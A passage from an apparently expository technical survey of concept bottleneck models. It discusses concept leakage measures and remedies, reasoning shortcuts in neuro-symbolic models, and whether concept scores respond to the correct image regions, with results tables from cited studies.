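CTL misses the code in the last row because it measures one score at a time, and ICL is also zero. The conditional measure misses the copied label because it can never exceed I(Y;X|C), the relevant information that the concepts lack. When the concept set is complete, the measure is zero whatever the scores contain. The tree shares this limitation, and it also tests only the soft scores of concepts that already appear on a path, so it misses leaks through any other concept. The tree is therefore better at locating leaks than at ruling them out.

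### Do leakage scores predict what happens under intervention?

Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores against a consequence of leakage. A label predictor that relies on extra information in the concept scores should do badly when all those scores are replaced with true values, because the replacement removes that information. The researchers measured how far the model's accuracy then fell below that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts.

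On one artificial dataset, they compared two CBMs that differed only in λ and both had 100% concept and label accuracy. The first had no shortfall, while the second had one of 67 percentage points and clearly higher CTL and ICL.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. CTL accounted for about half of the variation in the shortfall on CUB (correlation 0.72) and about a quarter on photographs of skin lesions (0.49). For ICL, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and were significant on five datasets.

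The researchers also tested an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which is computed by training small networks to predict each true concept from the other concepts' scores. Its correlation with the shortfall was lower than CTL's on every dataset and close to zero for skin lesions. It also indicated leakage in hard CBMs that had none by the other measures.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) obtained better results with the Oracle Impurity Score. The score's rank correlation with the amount of information unrelated to the concepts was between 0.66 and 0.90 on five datasets. The two findings are compatible because they compared different kinds of models and did not use interventions as the standard.

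### What causes leakage

Parisini and colleagues varied the design of their models to find out what increases leakage.

**Weak concept supervision.** Leakage fell as λ increased but never reached zero. Above a λ of about 10, the models learned the label less well, and leakage sometimes rose again.

**Scores with too much capacity.** Raw scores leaked more than probabilities, and a larger λ did less to reduce the leakage.

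The researchers removed enough concepts from each dataset to lower the accuracy achievable with true concepts, for example from 100% to 84% on CUB. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A label predictor that is too simple can increase leakage. With a linear predictor, leakage was higher in 7 of 9 comparisons when the label was a nonlinear function of the concepts. Without a side path, the encoder can learn to do the computation that the predictor cannot, and pass the result through the scores.

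These causes interact. Strong concept supervision did not generally make up for missing concepts or for a predictor that was too simple.

### Leakage in concept embedding models

The embeddings in concept embedding models can hold far more extra information than single scores can. Parisini and colleagues could not calculate CTL for them, because information estimates for a list of numbers are not comparable with those for a yes-or-no value. Instead, they measured how much information the embeddings contained about the label, without subtracting the information in the true concepts. The models' label accuracy was positively correlated with this measure and unrelated to their concept accuracy.

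Stronger concept supervision made each embedding more informative about both its own concept and the other concepts. In ordinary CBMs, stronger supervision instead reduces inter-concept leakage. Some of the added information about other concepts may be legitimate, since an embedding that captures its own concept better will also better predict correlated concepts.

Training can also cause what the researchers call alignment leakage. Training randomly replaces concept scores with their true values, which selects the embedding for the concept's true state. The model can therefore perform better under intervention by putting more label information into that embedding than into the other one. The researchers found alignment leakage on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

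Almudévar and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They withheld some of the factors that determine the label and measured how much information about those factors the models' internal representations contained beyond what was in the concepts. On two of five datasets, concept embedding models retained more of this information than ordinary networks trained without concepts.

### Independent training and hard scores

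The oldest remedy is independent training, in which the label predictor never learns to interpret the difference between scores such as 0.1 and 0.2. The extra information remains in the scores, because independent and sequential training use the same encoder and therefore have exactly the same leakage. Independent training changes only the label predictor's ability to use that information.

Rounding the concept scores removes more of the extra information but lowers accuracy. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez tried to make hard scores competitive. Their models draw yes-or-no concept values at random according to the encoder's probabilities, predict the label from each draw, and average the predictions.

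They traced part of the accuracy loss to encoders that treat concepts as independent. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 50%. Drawing the two separately produces an animal with both a quarter of the time and an animal with neither another quarter of the time. Their autoregressive encoder predicts each concept using the values it has already drawn. Once it has drawn "fur", it can rule out "scales". The table shows the results on CUB.

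| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with the smallest λ almost never got all the concepts right, yet it identified the species about as well as the best model. The autoregressive model came within one percentage point of the best label accuracy and predicted the concepts far more accurately than the other models. Part of its advantage over the soft models may come from its label predictor, which was a small neural network, while theirs were linear. It took about 4.6 hours to train, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model.

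These results apply to a complete concept set. When concepts were missing, Havasi and colleagues had to add a side path of unlabeled yes-or-no concepts to match the accuracy of the joint model. This moves the extra information from the named scores to the side path.

Rounding concept scores does not by itself prevent leakage, although Parisini and colleagues write that hard CBMs cannot leak by definition. A score that copies the label is already 0 or 1, so rounding does not change it. Independent training removes the incentive to learn such a score, but an encoder's mistakes can still depend on the label. For example, if an encoder detects beds in hotels but misses them in homes, its hard score for "bed" distinguishes hotels from homes even when every room has a bed.

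A set of hard scores can also identify the class without any leakage. In CUB, where concept labels are the same for a whole species, the 112 true values determine the species. Getting every concept right is therefore nearly the same task as identifying the species, which may be why the two figures for the autoregressive model are so close. An encoder could recognize the species and then fill in its attributes. None of the leakage measures would detect this, because the true concept values contain the same information.

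### Restricting each score to its concept

Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes scores sufficient but not minimal. A sufficient score contains everything about its concept, and a minimal one contains nothing else. Their minimal CBM aims for

I(Ĉᵢ;X|Cᵢ) = 0,

which means that the score reveals nothing more about the input to someone who knows the concept.

To approach this, they give each raw score a target that depends only on the concept: +3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. Training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the score and penalizes the squared distance between the encoder's output and the target. If the encoder gives beds in hotels a score of 3.4 and beds in homes a score of 2.6, the penalty pulls both towards 3. The noise hides small differences that remain. If the scores were 3.1 and 2.9, someone guessing the type of room from one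 noisy score would be right 54% of the time, compared with 50% without the score.

If a model met the condition exactly for every score, each score would be a fixed value plus independent noise, so the model could not use a code spread over several scores. The next table compares an ordinary CBM with the strictest minimal CBM. Extra information is the share of uncertainty about the withheld factors that the scores remove beyond what the concepts reveal.

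| Dataset | Extra information, CBM | Extra information, minimal CBM | Label accuracy, CBM | Label accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (a robot arm holding objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

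In the first two rows, the method removed the leakage completely, and the drop in accuracy shows how much of the ordinary CBM's accuracy came from it. The concepts in these datasets predict the label poorly, but the ordinary CBM was almost always right. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point on any dataset.

The method was much less effective on photographs. It removed only about a twentieth of the extra information on CIFAR-10, and the reduction on CUB was not much larger than the variation between training runs. One likely reason is that the encoder has to infer the concept from the image. When its prediction is uncertain, the score falls between the two targets at a point that depends on the image, so extra information remains. On CIFAR-10, the encoder predicted only 85% of the concepts correctly.

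A weaker penalty reduces accuracy less. On CUB, the version with the weakest penalty reached 78.3% accuracy, slightly above the ordinary CBM, but its extra information barely changed, at 3.4%. On the two artificial datasets, even this version removed all information about a factor irrelevant to the label, such as the object's vertical position. Ordinary CBMs had kept some of that information.

### Penalizing leakage during training

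Moreau and colleagues' model, f-CBM, instead adds task leakage itself to the training objective. Moreau and colleagues designed it for inputs that combine images and text. The penalty for each concept is

([I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))².

Training requires an estimate of the information that changes smoothly with the scores. The researchers therefore place a small bell curve around each score and add up the curves to estimate the density p of the scores, once for all examples and once for each class. The information is the average of log[p(ĉᵢ|y)/p(ĉᵢ)]. If the scores have the same distribution in every class, the ratio is always 1 and the information is zero.

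They also replace the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve instead of a single weight for each pair of concept and class. People can still inspect the curves, and the added flexibility should make the encoder less likely to compensate for a predictor that is too simple.

On news articles with photographs, adding the penalty reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. ICL also fell, although the penalty does not target it. Replacing the linear predictor reduced CTL less, from 0.208 to 0.145, but also halved the error in the concept scores.

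The loss of accuracy was greater on birds. With only 15 of the 200 species, f-CBM reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for an independent CBM and 91.3% for a network without concepts. Moreau and colleagues report that f-CBM had the lowest leakage in all their comparisons, but in their own figures its CTL was higher than the independent CBM's (0.045 versus 0.025) when they used a larger underlying network on the bird data.

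Like CTL, the penalty does not detect a code spread over several scores. It also compares only amounts of information, so it would not penalize a score that lost 0.2 bits of relevant information about its concept and gained 0.2 bits from elsewhere. Because training minimizes the same quantity that the evaluation reports, a low CTL is weaker evidence for f-CBM than for other models. The intervention test is more independent, and f-CBM was the only one of four models whose accuracy on it rose consistently as the researchers corrected more concepts.

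The concept labels can also hide leakage. For the news articles, the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts, and other networks labeled each article by how similar its text and photograph were to each concept's name. These similarity scores can carry class information whatever the names are. The penalty treats the labels as the true concepts, so it counts any class information in them as legitimate and measures no leakage in a concept score that reproduces it.

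## Can correct answers and correct rules come with wrong concepts?

Concept labels are expensive, so some concept-based models learn without them. In neuro-symbolic models, people usually write the label predictor as a set of logical rules, and the encoder learns only from the final labels. Any concept scores that give the right answers under the rules then satisfy the training objective.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its encoder outputs "red light" whenever a pedestrian is in view, the car still stops whenever it should. The rule and every answer are correct, but the explanation for stopping in front of a pedestrian is "red light". This is called a reasoning shortcut, where a model assigns the wrong meanings to concepts but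 still gets every label right. It becomes dangerous if someone reuses the encoder in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would drive towards pedestrians.

### Sixteen ways to read two digits

Let β be the rule that maps the true concepts c to the label, and let α map the true concepts to the ones the encoder reports. As *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) states the condition, a relabeling α leaves the output unchanged if

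β(α(c)) = β(c).

If this holds for every combination of concepts in the data, the model gets every label right. The intended α leaves the concepts unchanged, and any other α that meets the condition is a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose each image shows two binary digits and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 otherwise. An encoder that processes both digits together can report any pair of digits for any image. For each of the four possible images, two of the four pairs give the right label, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign pairs to images and get every label right. The table shows the intended assignment and two of the 15 others, which are shortcuts.

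| True digits | Label | Intended | Flipped | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An encoder applied to each digit separately has far fewer options. It can output the digit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. The last two fail because they discard information that the label depends on. Only 2 perfect solutions remain, the intended one and the flipped one. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of reasoning shortcuts by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), reports the same result.

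The flipped solution has no side path. Each score has the wrong name, but it depends on a single digit and contains exactly the same information as the true digit, so every leakage measure is zero.

Separate encoding removed 14 of the 15 shortcuts without using concept labels or reducing accuracy. Flexibility therefore has a drawback that the expressivity theorems do not cover, because every additional function the encoder can compute is another possible wrong meaning for its concepts.

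Whether encoding digits separately removes all the shortcuts depends on the rule. With three digits, flipping all of them turns 0, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 1 and changes the XOR from 0 to 1. If the same encoder reads each of the three digits separately, only the intended solution is left. Marconato and colleagues' survey gives a general condition for an encoder that processes k objects one at a time. The rule must produce a different label for each value that all k objects can share. Addition of two digits meets this condition because two copies of the digit c add up to 2c, which is different for each c, while the XOR of two digits doesn't because 0, 0 and 1, 1 have the same label.

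When the condition holds, the concept error is at most on the order of the k-th root of the label error. With two objects (k = 2), a label error of 0.01% would guarantee only that the concept error is at most on the order of 1%.

### Counting shortcuts and finding their causes

Marconato and colleagues proved a general formula for the number of perfect solutions. It assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that these determine the label. It also counts only deterministic solutions, in which the encoder always reports the same concepts for the same true ones. Their number is

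Σ_α 1[β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in the training data],

where α runs over all the relabelings that the encoder can express, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

If the encoder is unrestricted and every combination of concepts occurs, the number of ways the encoder can produce correct labels is easy to calculate. For each of the M combinations that share a label, the encoder can report any of the M, which gives Mᴹ possibilities for that label. Multiplying over the labels gives 2² × 2² = 16 for XOR and about 5 × 10⁷⁸ for the sum of two digits from 0 to 9. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes one possibility for the sum, in which the encoder reads every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2.

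Four factors determine the number of shortcuts.

If the label is 2c₁ + c₂ for two binary concepts, each combination of concept values has its own label, so no shortcut exists. If the label is "c₁ or c₂", three of the four combinations share a label.

Each additional combination of concepts in the training data adds a condition that α must meet. But for XOR, shortcuts remain even when the data contain every combination.

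Two additions to the training objective reduce the number of possible solutions. A reconstruction penalty, like the one for self-explaining neural networks, keeps the encoder from assigning the same concepts to different combinations. This reduces the number from Mᴹ to M!, and from 16 to 4 for XOR. Concept labels for ν of the M combinations reduce it from Mᴹ to Mᴹ⁻ᵛ. For XOR, labeling one pair of digits for each XOR label leaves 4 solutions, and combining these labels with the penalty leaves only the intended one.

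**The encoder's architecture.** Separate encoding shortens the list of relabelings to consider.

Because the count does not depend on a trained model, designers can look for shortcuts before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides tasks with known shortcuts and a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two concept values that can be swapped. These methods need care on realistic tasks. According to *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026), applying the published definition of such symmetries to a real benchmark with varied concepts gives a "confident, wrong, and unstable number".

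Some systems use the rules only as constraints during training, so a model can satisfy them trivially. For example, an encoder that never detects pedestrians never violates the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this simpler failure from learning concepts with the wrong meanings.

### Do networks learn the shortcuts?

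The count shows which shortcuts are possible but doesn't measure how often training finds them. Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic systems, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), on the XOR of three digits and on digit addition. They trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 nearly perfect models per task. When the encoder processed the digits together, all of the XOR models and 83% to 100% of the addition models learned a shortcut. When it processed each digit separately, none of the models did. The training data already contained every combination of digits, so more data would not have helped.

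Separate encoding was not enough to ensure correct concepts when the data were incomplete. In a second addition task, the training images showed only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits. The even pairs, in either order, were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. Each has one digit from the group 0, 2, 4 and one from the group 6, 8. If the encoder adds 1 to every digit in the first group and subtracts 1 from every digit in the second, all the sums stay the same. The same works for shifts of up to 5, beyond which a value would exceed 9. Counting the correct reading, there are six ways to read the even digits. The odd pairs (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9) also allow six, so the paper's equations have 36 solutions, not the 49 it reports.

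Correct labels for one even digit and one odd digit determine both shifts, so concept labels for the digits 4 and 9 are in principle enough supervision for this task. The table shows the F1 scores for the concepts in practice. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect encoder scores 100%. The entropy term encourages the encoder to use all ten digits equally often.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | LTN |
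|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy term | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Labels and entropy term | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

With nothing added, the models had F1 scores between 85% and 99% on the sums but read almost every digit wrong. Reconstruction didn't help because it leaves a shortcut in which the encoder shifts every digit by 5. This turns even digits into odd ones and vice versa, but all ten readings are still different.

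The labels for 4 and 9 had little effect on their own. Semantic Loss scored about as well as an encoder that reads only those two digits correctly. The other two systems must have misread even 4 and 9, because reading them correctly would have brought the average to about 20%. The counting result describes perfect solutions, but training can stop at an imperfect one that contradicts the concept labels.

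Training on a second task with the same concepts worked better. When the only training examples are the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, an encoder can read the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right. All three systems had concept scores of about 0% when trained on these sums alone. But this reading gives wrong products, and when the systems had to predict both the sum and the product, their concept scores rose to between 98% and 100%.

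The researchers also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Without concept labels, the model's F1 score was 71.4% for actions and 39.4% for concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene. Adding the concept labels for the 16,000 training images raised the concept score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%.

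Shortcuts can't explain all the remaining concept errors. An encoder trained only on the concept labels scored 60.3%, which means much of the difficulty lies in the images and the labels, some of which are poor.

### When the model also learns the rules

A concept bottleneck model usually learns its label predictor, which adds a second source of ambiguity. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn both the concepts and the label predictor without concept labels. The learned concepts then have no names, so the researchers ignore differences in naming. A model has the intended meaning if each learned concept matches one true concept, allowing for reordered concepts or renamed values, and if the rules undo those changes. Flipping both digits in the XOR task is therefore acceptable,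 since people can rename the values afterwards.

Any other model with perfect labels has what they call a joint reasoning shortcut. In their main example, the model has to determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs include every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. The encoder can reduce each digit to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, and the label predictor can subtract the second number from the first instead of adding them. The result is 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for two digits of the same kind, so every training label is right. For an even digit followed by an odd one, the result is −1 instead of 1.

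Learning the rules along with the concepts greatly increases the number of shortcuts. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rules are fixed and about 100,000 when they are learned.

Their main theorem states when a model must recover both the concepts and the rules. As before, the input must determine the concepts, and the concepts must determine the label. The label predictor must also satisfy extremality, which means that the model does not become more confident in its answer when it splits probability between two combinations of concepts that lead to different labels. If the task also has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended meaning. The theorem thus reduces an infinite range of possible models to a finite count of these shortcuts, but it applies only if that count is zero, which is rare without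 further restrictions.

The experiments match the theorem. The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for a CBM trained without concept labels. The researchers first matched its concepts to the true ones as well as possible. To test the rules, they gave the label predictor the true concepts.

| Task | Labels | Concepts | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits (no joint shortcuts) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
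| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Clevr (images of simple objects, three classes) | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

All these models processed digits or objects separately. The other designs also failed on the second task, where no concept score exceeded 0.49. DeepProbLog, which received the correct rules, scored 0.43 there and 0.25 on Clevr.

Bortolotti and colleagues then measured how much supervision a CBM needed to handle pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, which were missing from its training data. Concept supervision means labels for the digits, and rule supervision means training the label predictor on the true digits, as in independent training.

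| Concept supervision | Rule supervision | Label score, training combinations | Label score, missing combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A label score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, as one would expect if the model had learned to subtract. The model learned a wrong rule even with full concept labels. With full supervision of both kinds, the answers were right, but the rules still scored only 0.69 on the missing combination when given the true digits, and that score varied widely between runs.

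In another test, with no missing combinations, more concept labels improved both concepts and rules. Reconstruction, the entropy term and contrastive learning improved neither. Contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give altered versions of an image the same concepts, did stop it from merging different digits into one.

### Choosing a remedy

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but the number needed depends on the encoder. An unrestricted encoder can output the right concepts for every labeled combination and the wrong ones for the rest. In the worst case, people must therefore label every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. An encoder that processes objects separately needs fewer labels because it can apply what it learns about a digit in one pair to other pairs that contain it.

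A version that needs fewer labels uses prototypes, which are averages of the network's representations of a few labeled examples per concept. The encoder assigns each input to the concept with the nearest prototype. If the concepts form clearly separate clusters, one labeled example of each can reduce the count as much as full concept labels, according to Marconato and colleagues' survey. Prototypes prevented the shortcuts on digits and artificial scenes. On the driving data, none of the four remedies that the survey lists as tested, including prototypes and concept labels, prevented all of them.

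Separate encoding needs no concept labels, but the designer must isolate the objects. This is simple for two digits in separate images and much harder for a street scene, where it requires annotated outlines or an object detector that makes its own mistakes. Separate encoding also doesn't determine how each object is labeled, so a classifier applied to one object at a time could still label every pedestrian a red light.

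Additional tasks help only if they break the symmetries that the first task leaves. Suppose the training pairs are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. According to the survey, also training on the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the intended reading. But an encoder could still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, since neither sums nor products depend on order. A third task, predicting whether the first digit is larger, rules this out. Each task needs its own labels, and there is no general method for finding a sufficient set of tasks.

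When ambiguity remains, a model can at least report it. For an image of the digits 1, 0 in the XOR task, the labels fit the readings 1, 0 and 0, 1 equally well, so the model should give each a probability of 50%. Many neuro-symbolic systems can't do this because they predict each concept independently. If they give each digit a 50% chance of being 1, half of the probability goes to the impossible combinations 0, 0 and 1, 1, which give the wrong label, as in the example of fur and scales.

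The survey describes two methods that avoid this problem. BEARS trains 5 to 10 encoders to predict the labels accurately while using different concepts, then averages their concept predictions. In the driving example, the encoders would agree about green lights and disagree about pedestrians and red lights, so a user would know which concepts to distrust. NeSyDM trains one encoder that fills in the concepts step by step, much like Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive encoder. In experiments, its confidence reflected its accuracy at least as well as that of BEARS.

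Neither method determines the right meaning, but the uncertainty shows where concept labels would be most useful. The researchers needed fewer labels when they chose concepts by BEARS's uncertainty than when they used the confidence of an ordinary neuro-symbolic model. An ordinary model's confidence tends to be as high for its wrong concepts as for its right ones.

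## What evidence in the image do concept scores respond to?

Even a model trained with a label for every concept can learn to base a concept's score on the wrong part of the image. For example, the labels record whether a bird has a black tail, but not where the tail is. If birds with a certain kind of head always have black tails, a score that responds to the head fits the labels just as well. To find out what a score responds to, researchers either compute which pixels influence it or change the image and measure whether the score changes.

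### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence one of a network's outputs. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, computed such maps for CBMs trained on CUB. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". This happened with both joint and independent training, in images whose concepts the models predicted correctly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also reports that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps, and that a model could predict a concept about a body part that was not visible.

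These findings were examples rather than measurements. Saliency maps are also explanations made after training, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods were poorly suited to CBMs. A map that highlights the wrong part of an image may therefore reflect a fault in the saliency method rather than in the CBM.

*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a benchmark. CUB records the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph. For each concept about a body part, Huang and colleagues placed a 90 × 90 pixel box around the peak of the concept's saliency map and checked whether the box contained the part. For ordinary CBMs built on eight different networks, it did so in 11.7% to 26.2% of cases. The box covers about 16% of a 224 × 224 image, the usual size for such networks, so a randomly placed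 box would contain the part about as often as one placed using the weaker models' maps.

Huang and colleagues also built a CBM that compares separate regions of the image with learned patterns for body parts. This model passed in 42.4% to 70.5% of cases. Part of the improvement may come from the maps, because the new model's maps show its own comparisons, while the other models' maps came from a general saliency method. Removing parts of the image tests the models without relying on maps. When the researchers removed the head from one photograph, an ordinary CBM's probability for "gray forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. Removing the relevant parts considerably reduced the new model's concept accuracy.

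### Changing the rest of the image

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that fully determines the concept. A model respects locality if each score depends only on its concept's region.

In their most severe test, an algorithm searched for the change outside the region that altered the score the most. The test images were artificial, with a triangle or a square in each position. The shapes were independent, so one shape gave no information about another, and every encoder had perfect concept accuracy. Even so, the changes the algorithm found altered the scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in encoders with seven layers.

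Such a search can produce images unlike any the model would normally receive. It measures how far irrelevant pixels could move a score, not how much they usually do. A milder test blacks out either the relevant part or an unrelated part and measures the average change in the score:

| Images | Model | Relevant part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
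| Artificial shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The CBM in the first row has seven layers. The adversarial search could change its scores completely, but under masking they depended mainly on the right shape. On CUB, the scores barely depended on which part the researchers hid. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's color after the researchers covered the tail.

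Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models partly because the adversarial search had less effect on them (0.724, compared with 1.000 for the CBM). The masking results don't support this recommendation. The embedding models' scores changed less on real images, but masking relevant and unrelated parts affected them about equally, even on the artificial shapes.

A formal result shows how correlated concepts make this possible. Suppose that a model already knows some concepts, and that s of their values serve as clues to another concept. Each clue occurs in at least a share β of images and, when it occurs, is right with a probability of at least 1 − α. Raman and colleagues prove that a predictor using only the clues can have an error of at most

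α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The second term is the chance that no clue occurs, assuming the clues are independent. With five clues that each occur in half the images and are right 95% of the time, the limit is 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%, so a model could predict tail color with about 92% accuracy from the rest of the bird. In line with this, training on more varied combinations of concepts made scores more consistent between images with the same true value for a concept.

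Tests of what information a score contains can miss the problem. On the artificial shapes, the Oracle Impurity Score, the older leakage measure, stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 for encoders of every depth, although the adversarial search affected the deeper encoders much more.

### One set of labels per species

In CUB, all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so a model can get every concept right just by recognizing the species. This strongly encourages models to use the wrong evidence. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined the labels first and then the models trained on them.

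In the original dataset, one online worker also labeled the attributes in each photograph and recorded how certain each judgment was. These per-image labels agree with the species labels for about 82% of image–concept pairs. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure, 82.5%. Agreement rises only to 84% when the comparison is limited to the judgments that workers were most certain about, which make up 55% of the pairs.

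Some disagreements arise because a body part is out of view, or because males and females of a species look different. Workers also made mistakes, such as describing a tail in a photograph that showed only the head. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker recorded an attribute that the species label marks as absent.

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can greatly exceed 82% concept accuracy only by inferring concepts from the species. CBMs trained on the species labels reach about 95%. But a model that judged each photograph correctly could also exceed 82%, because the majority vote behind the species labels removes many of the workers' individual mistakes. CBMs trained only on per-image labels matched 84% of the species labels, slightly more than the workers' 82%. They may have averaged out the workers' mistakes, or they too may have recognized the species.

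The audit also tested how well the attributes identify a species. The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on the per-image labels alone, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. CBMs and concept embedding models often exceed 70%, so the recorded attributes cannot account for all of their accuracy. The researchers treat 37.5% as a reference point, not an upper limit. Mistakes in the labels lower it, and a model that receives the photograph can use finer differences that a yes-or-no label omits.

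### Birds with one changed attribute

To separate species from their usual attributes, Bader and colleagues used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The pictures cover 33 species and 768 combinations of species and attribute. For the blue jay, a model should predict a yellow crown if it uses the crown itself and a blue one if it infers the color from the species.

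| Model or group | New attribute detected | Old attribute correctly reported absent | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM, independent, per-image labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

In the blue jay example, a CBM predicted exactly the concept labels of an ordinary blue jay. The independent CBM still predicted the old attribute in almost half the pictures. Per-image labels made these predictions less frequent but did not help the model detect the new attribute.

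Models kept predicting attributes that were no longer in the image, which is stronger evidence that they infer concepts from the species than their failure to detect new attributes. Bader and colleagues point out that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would, but a model that usually predicts "absent" will do badly on new attributes whatever evidence it uses. One CBM with a separate network for each concept detected only 0.4% of the new attributes, yet its concept accuracy on CUB was 79.4%.

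The models were trained on photographs, so some errors may come from the switch to generated images. To limit this risk, the researchers chose species that a separate classifier always recognized in generated images, and they removed attributes that people could not reliably identify.

### Do the scores account for the predictions?

A model's predictions may also depend on information that its concept scores don't contain. To measure this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the species from the scores, then subtracted the probe's accuracy from the model's own. They compared a jointly trained CBM with a concept embedding model, whose label predictor receives an embedding for each concept.

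| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Gap (points) | Probe on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | Species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 | 75.0% |
| Concept embedding model | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 | 68.6% |
| CBM | Species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 | – |
| CBM | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 | – |

The embedding model identified more species than the probe on its concept scores did. A linear probe on the embeddings recovered nearly all of the model's accuracy, so the embeddings contained the information missing from the scores.

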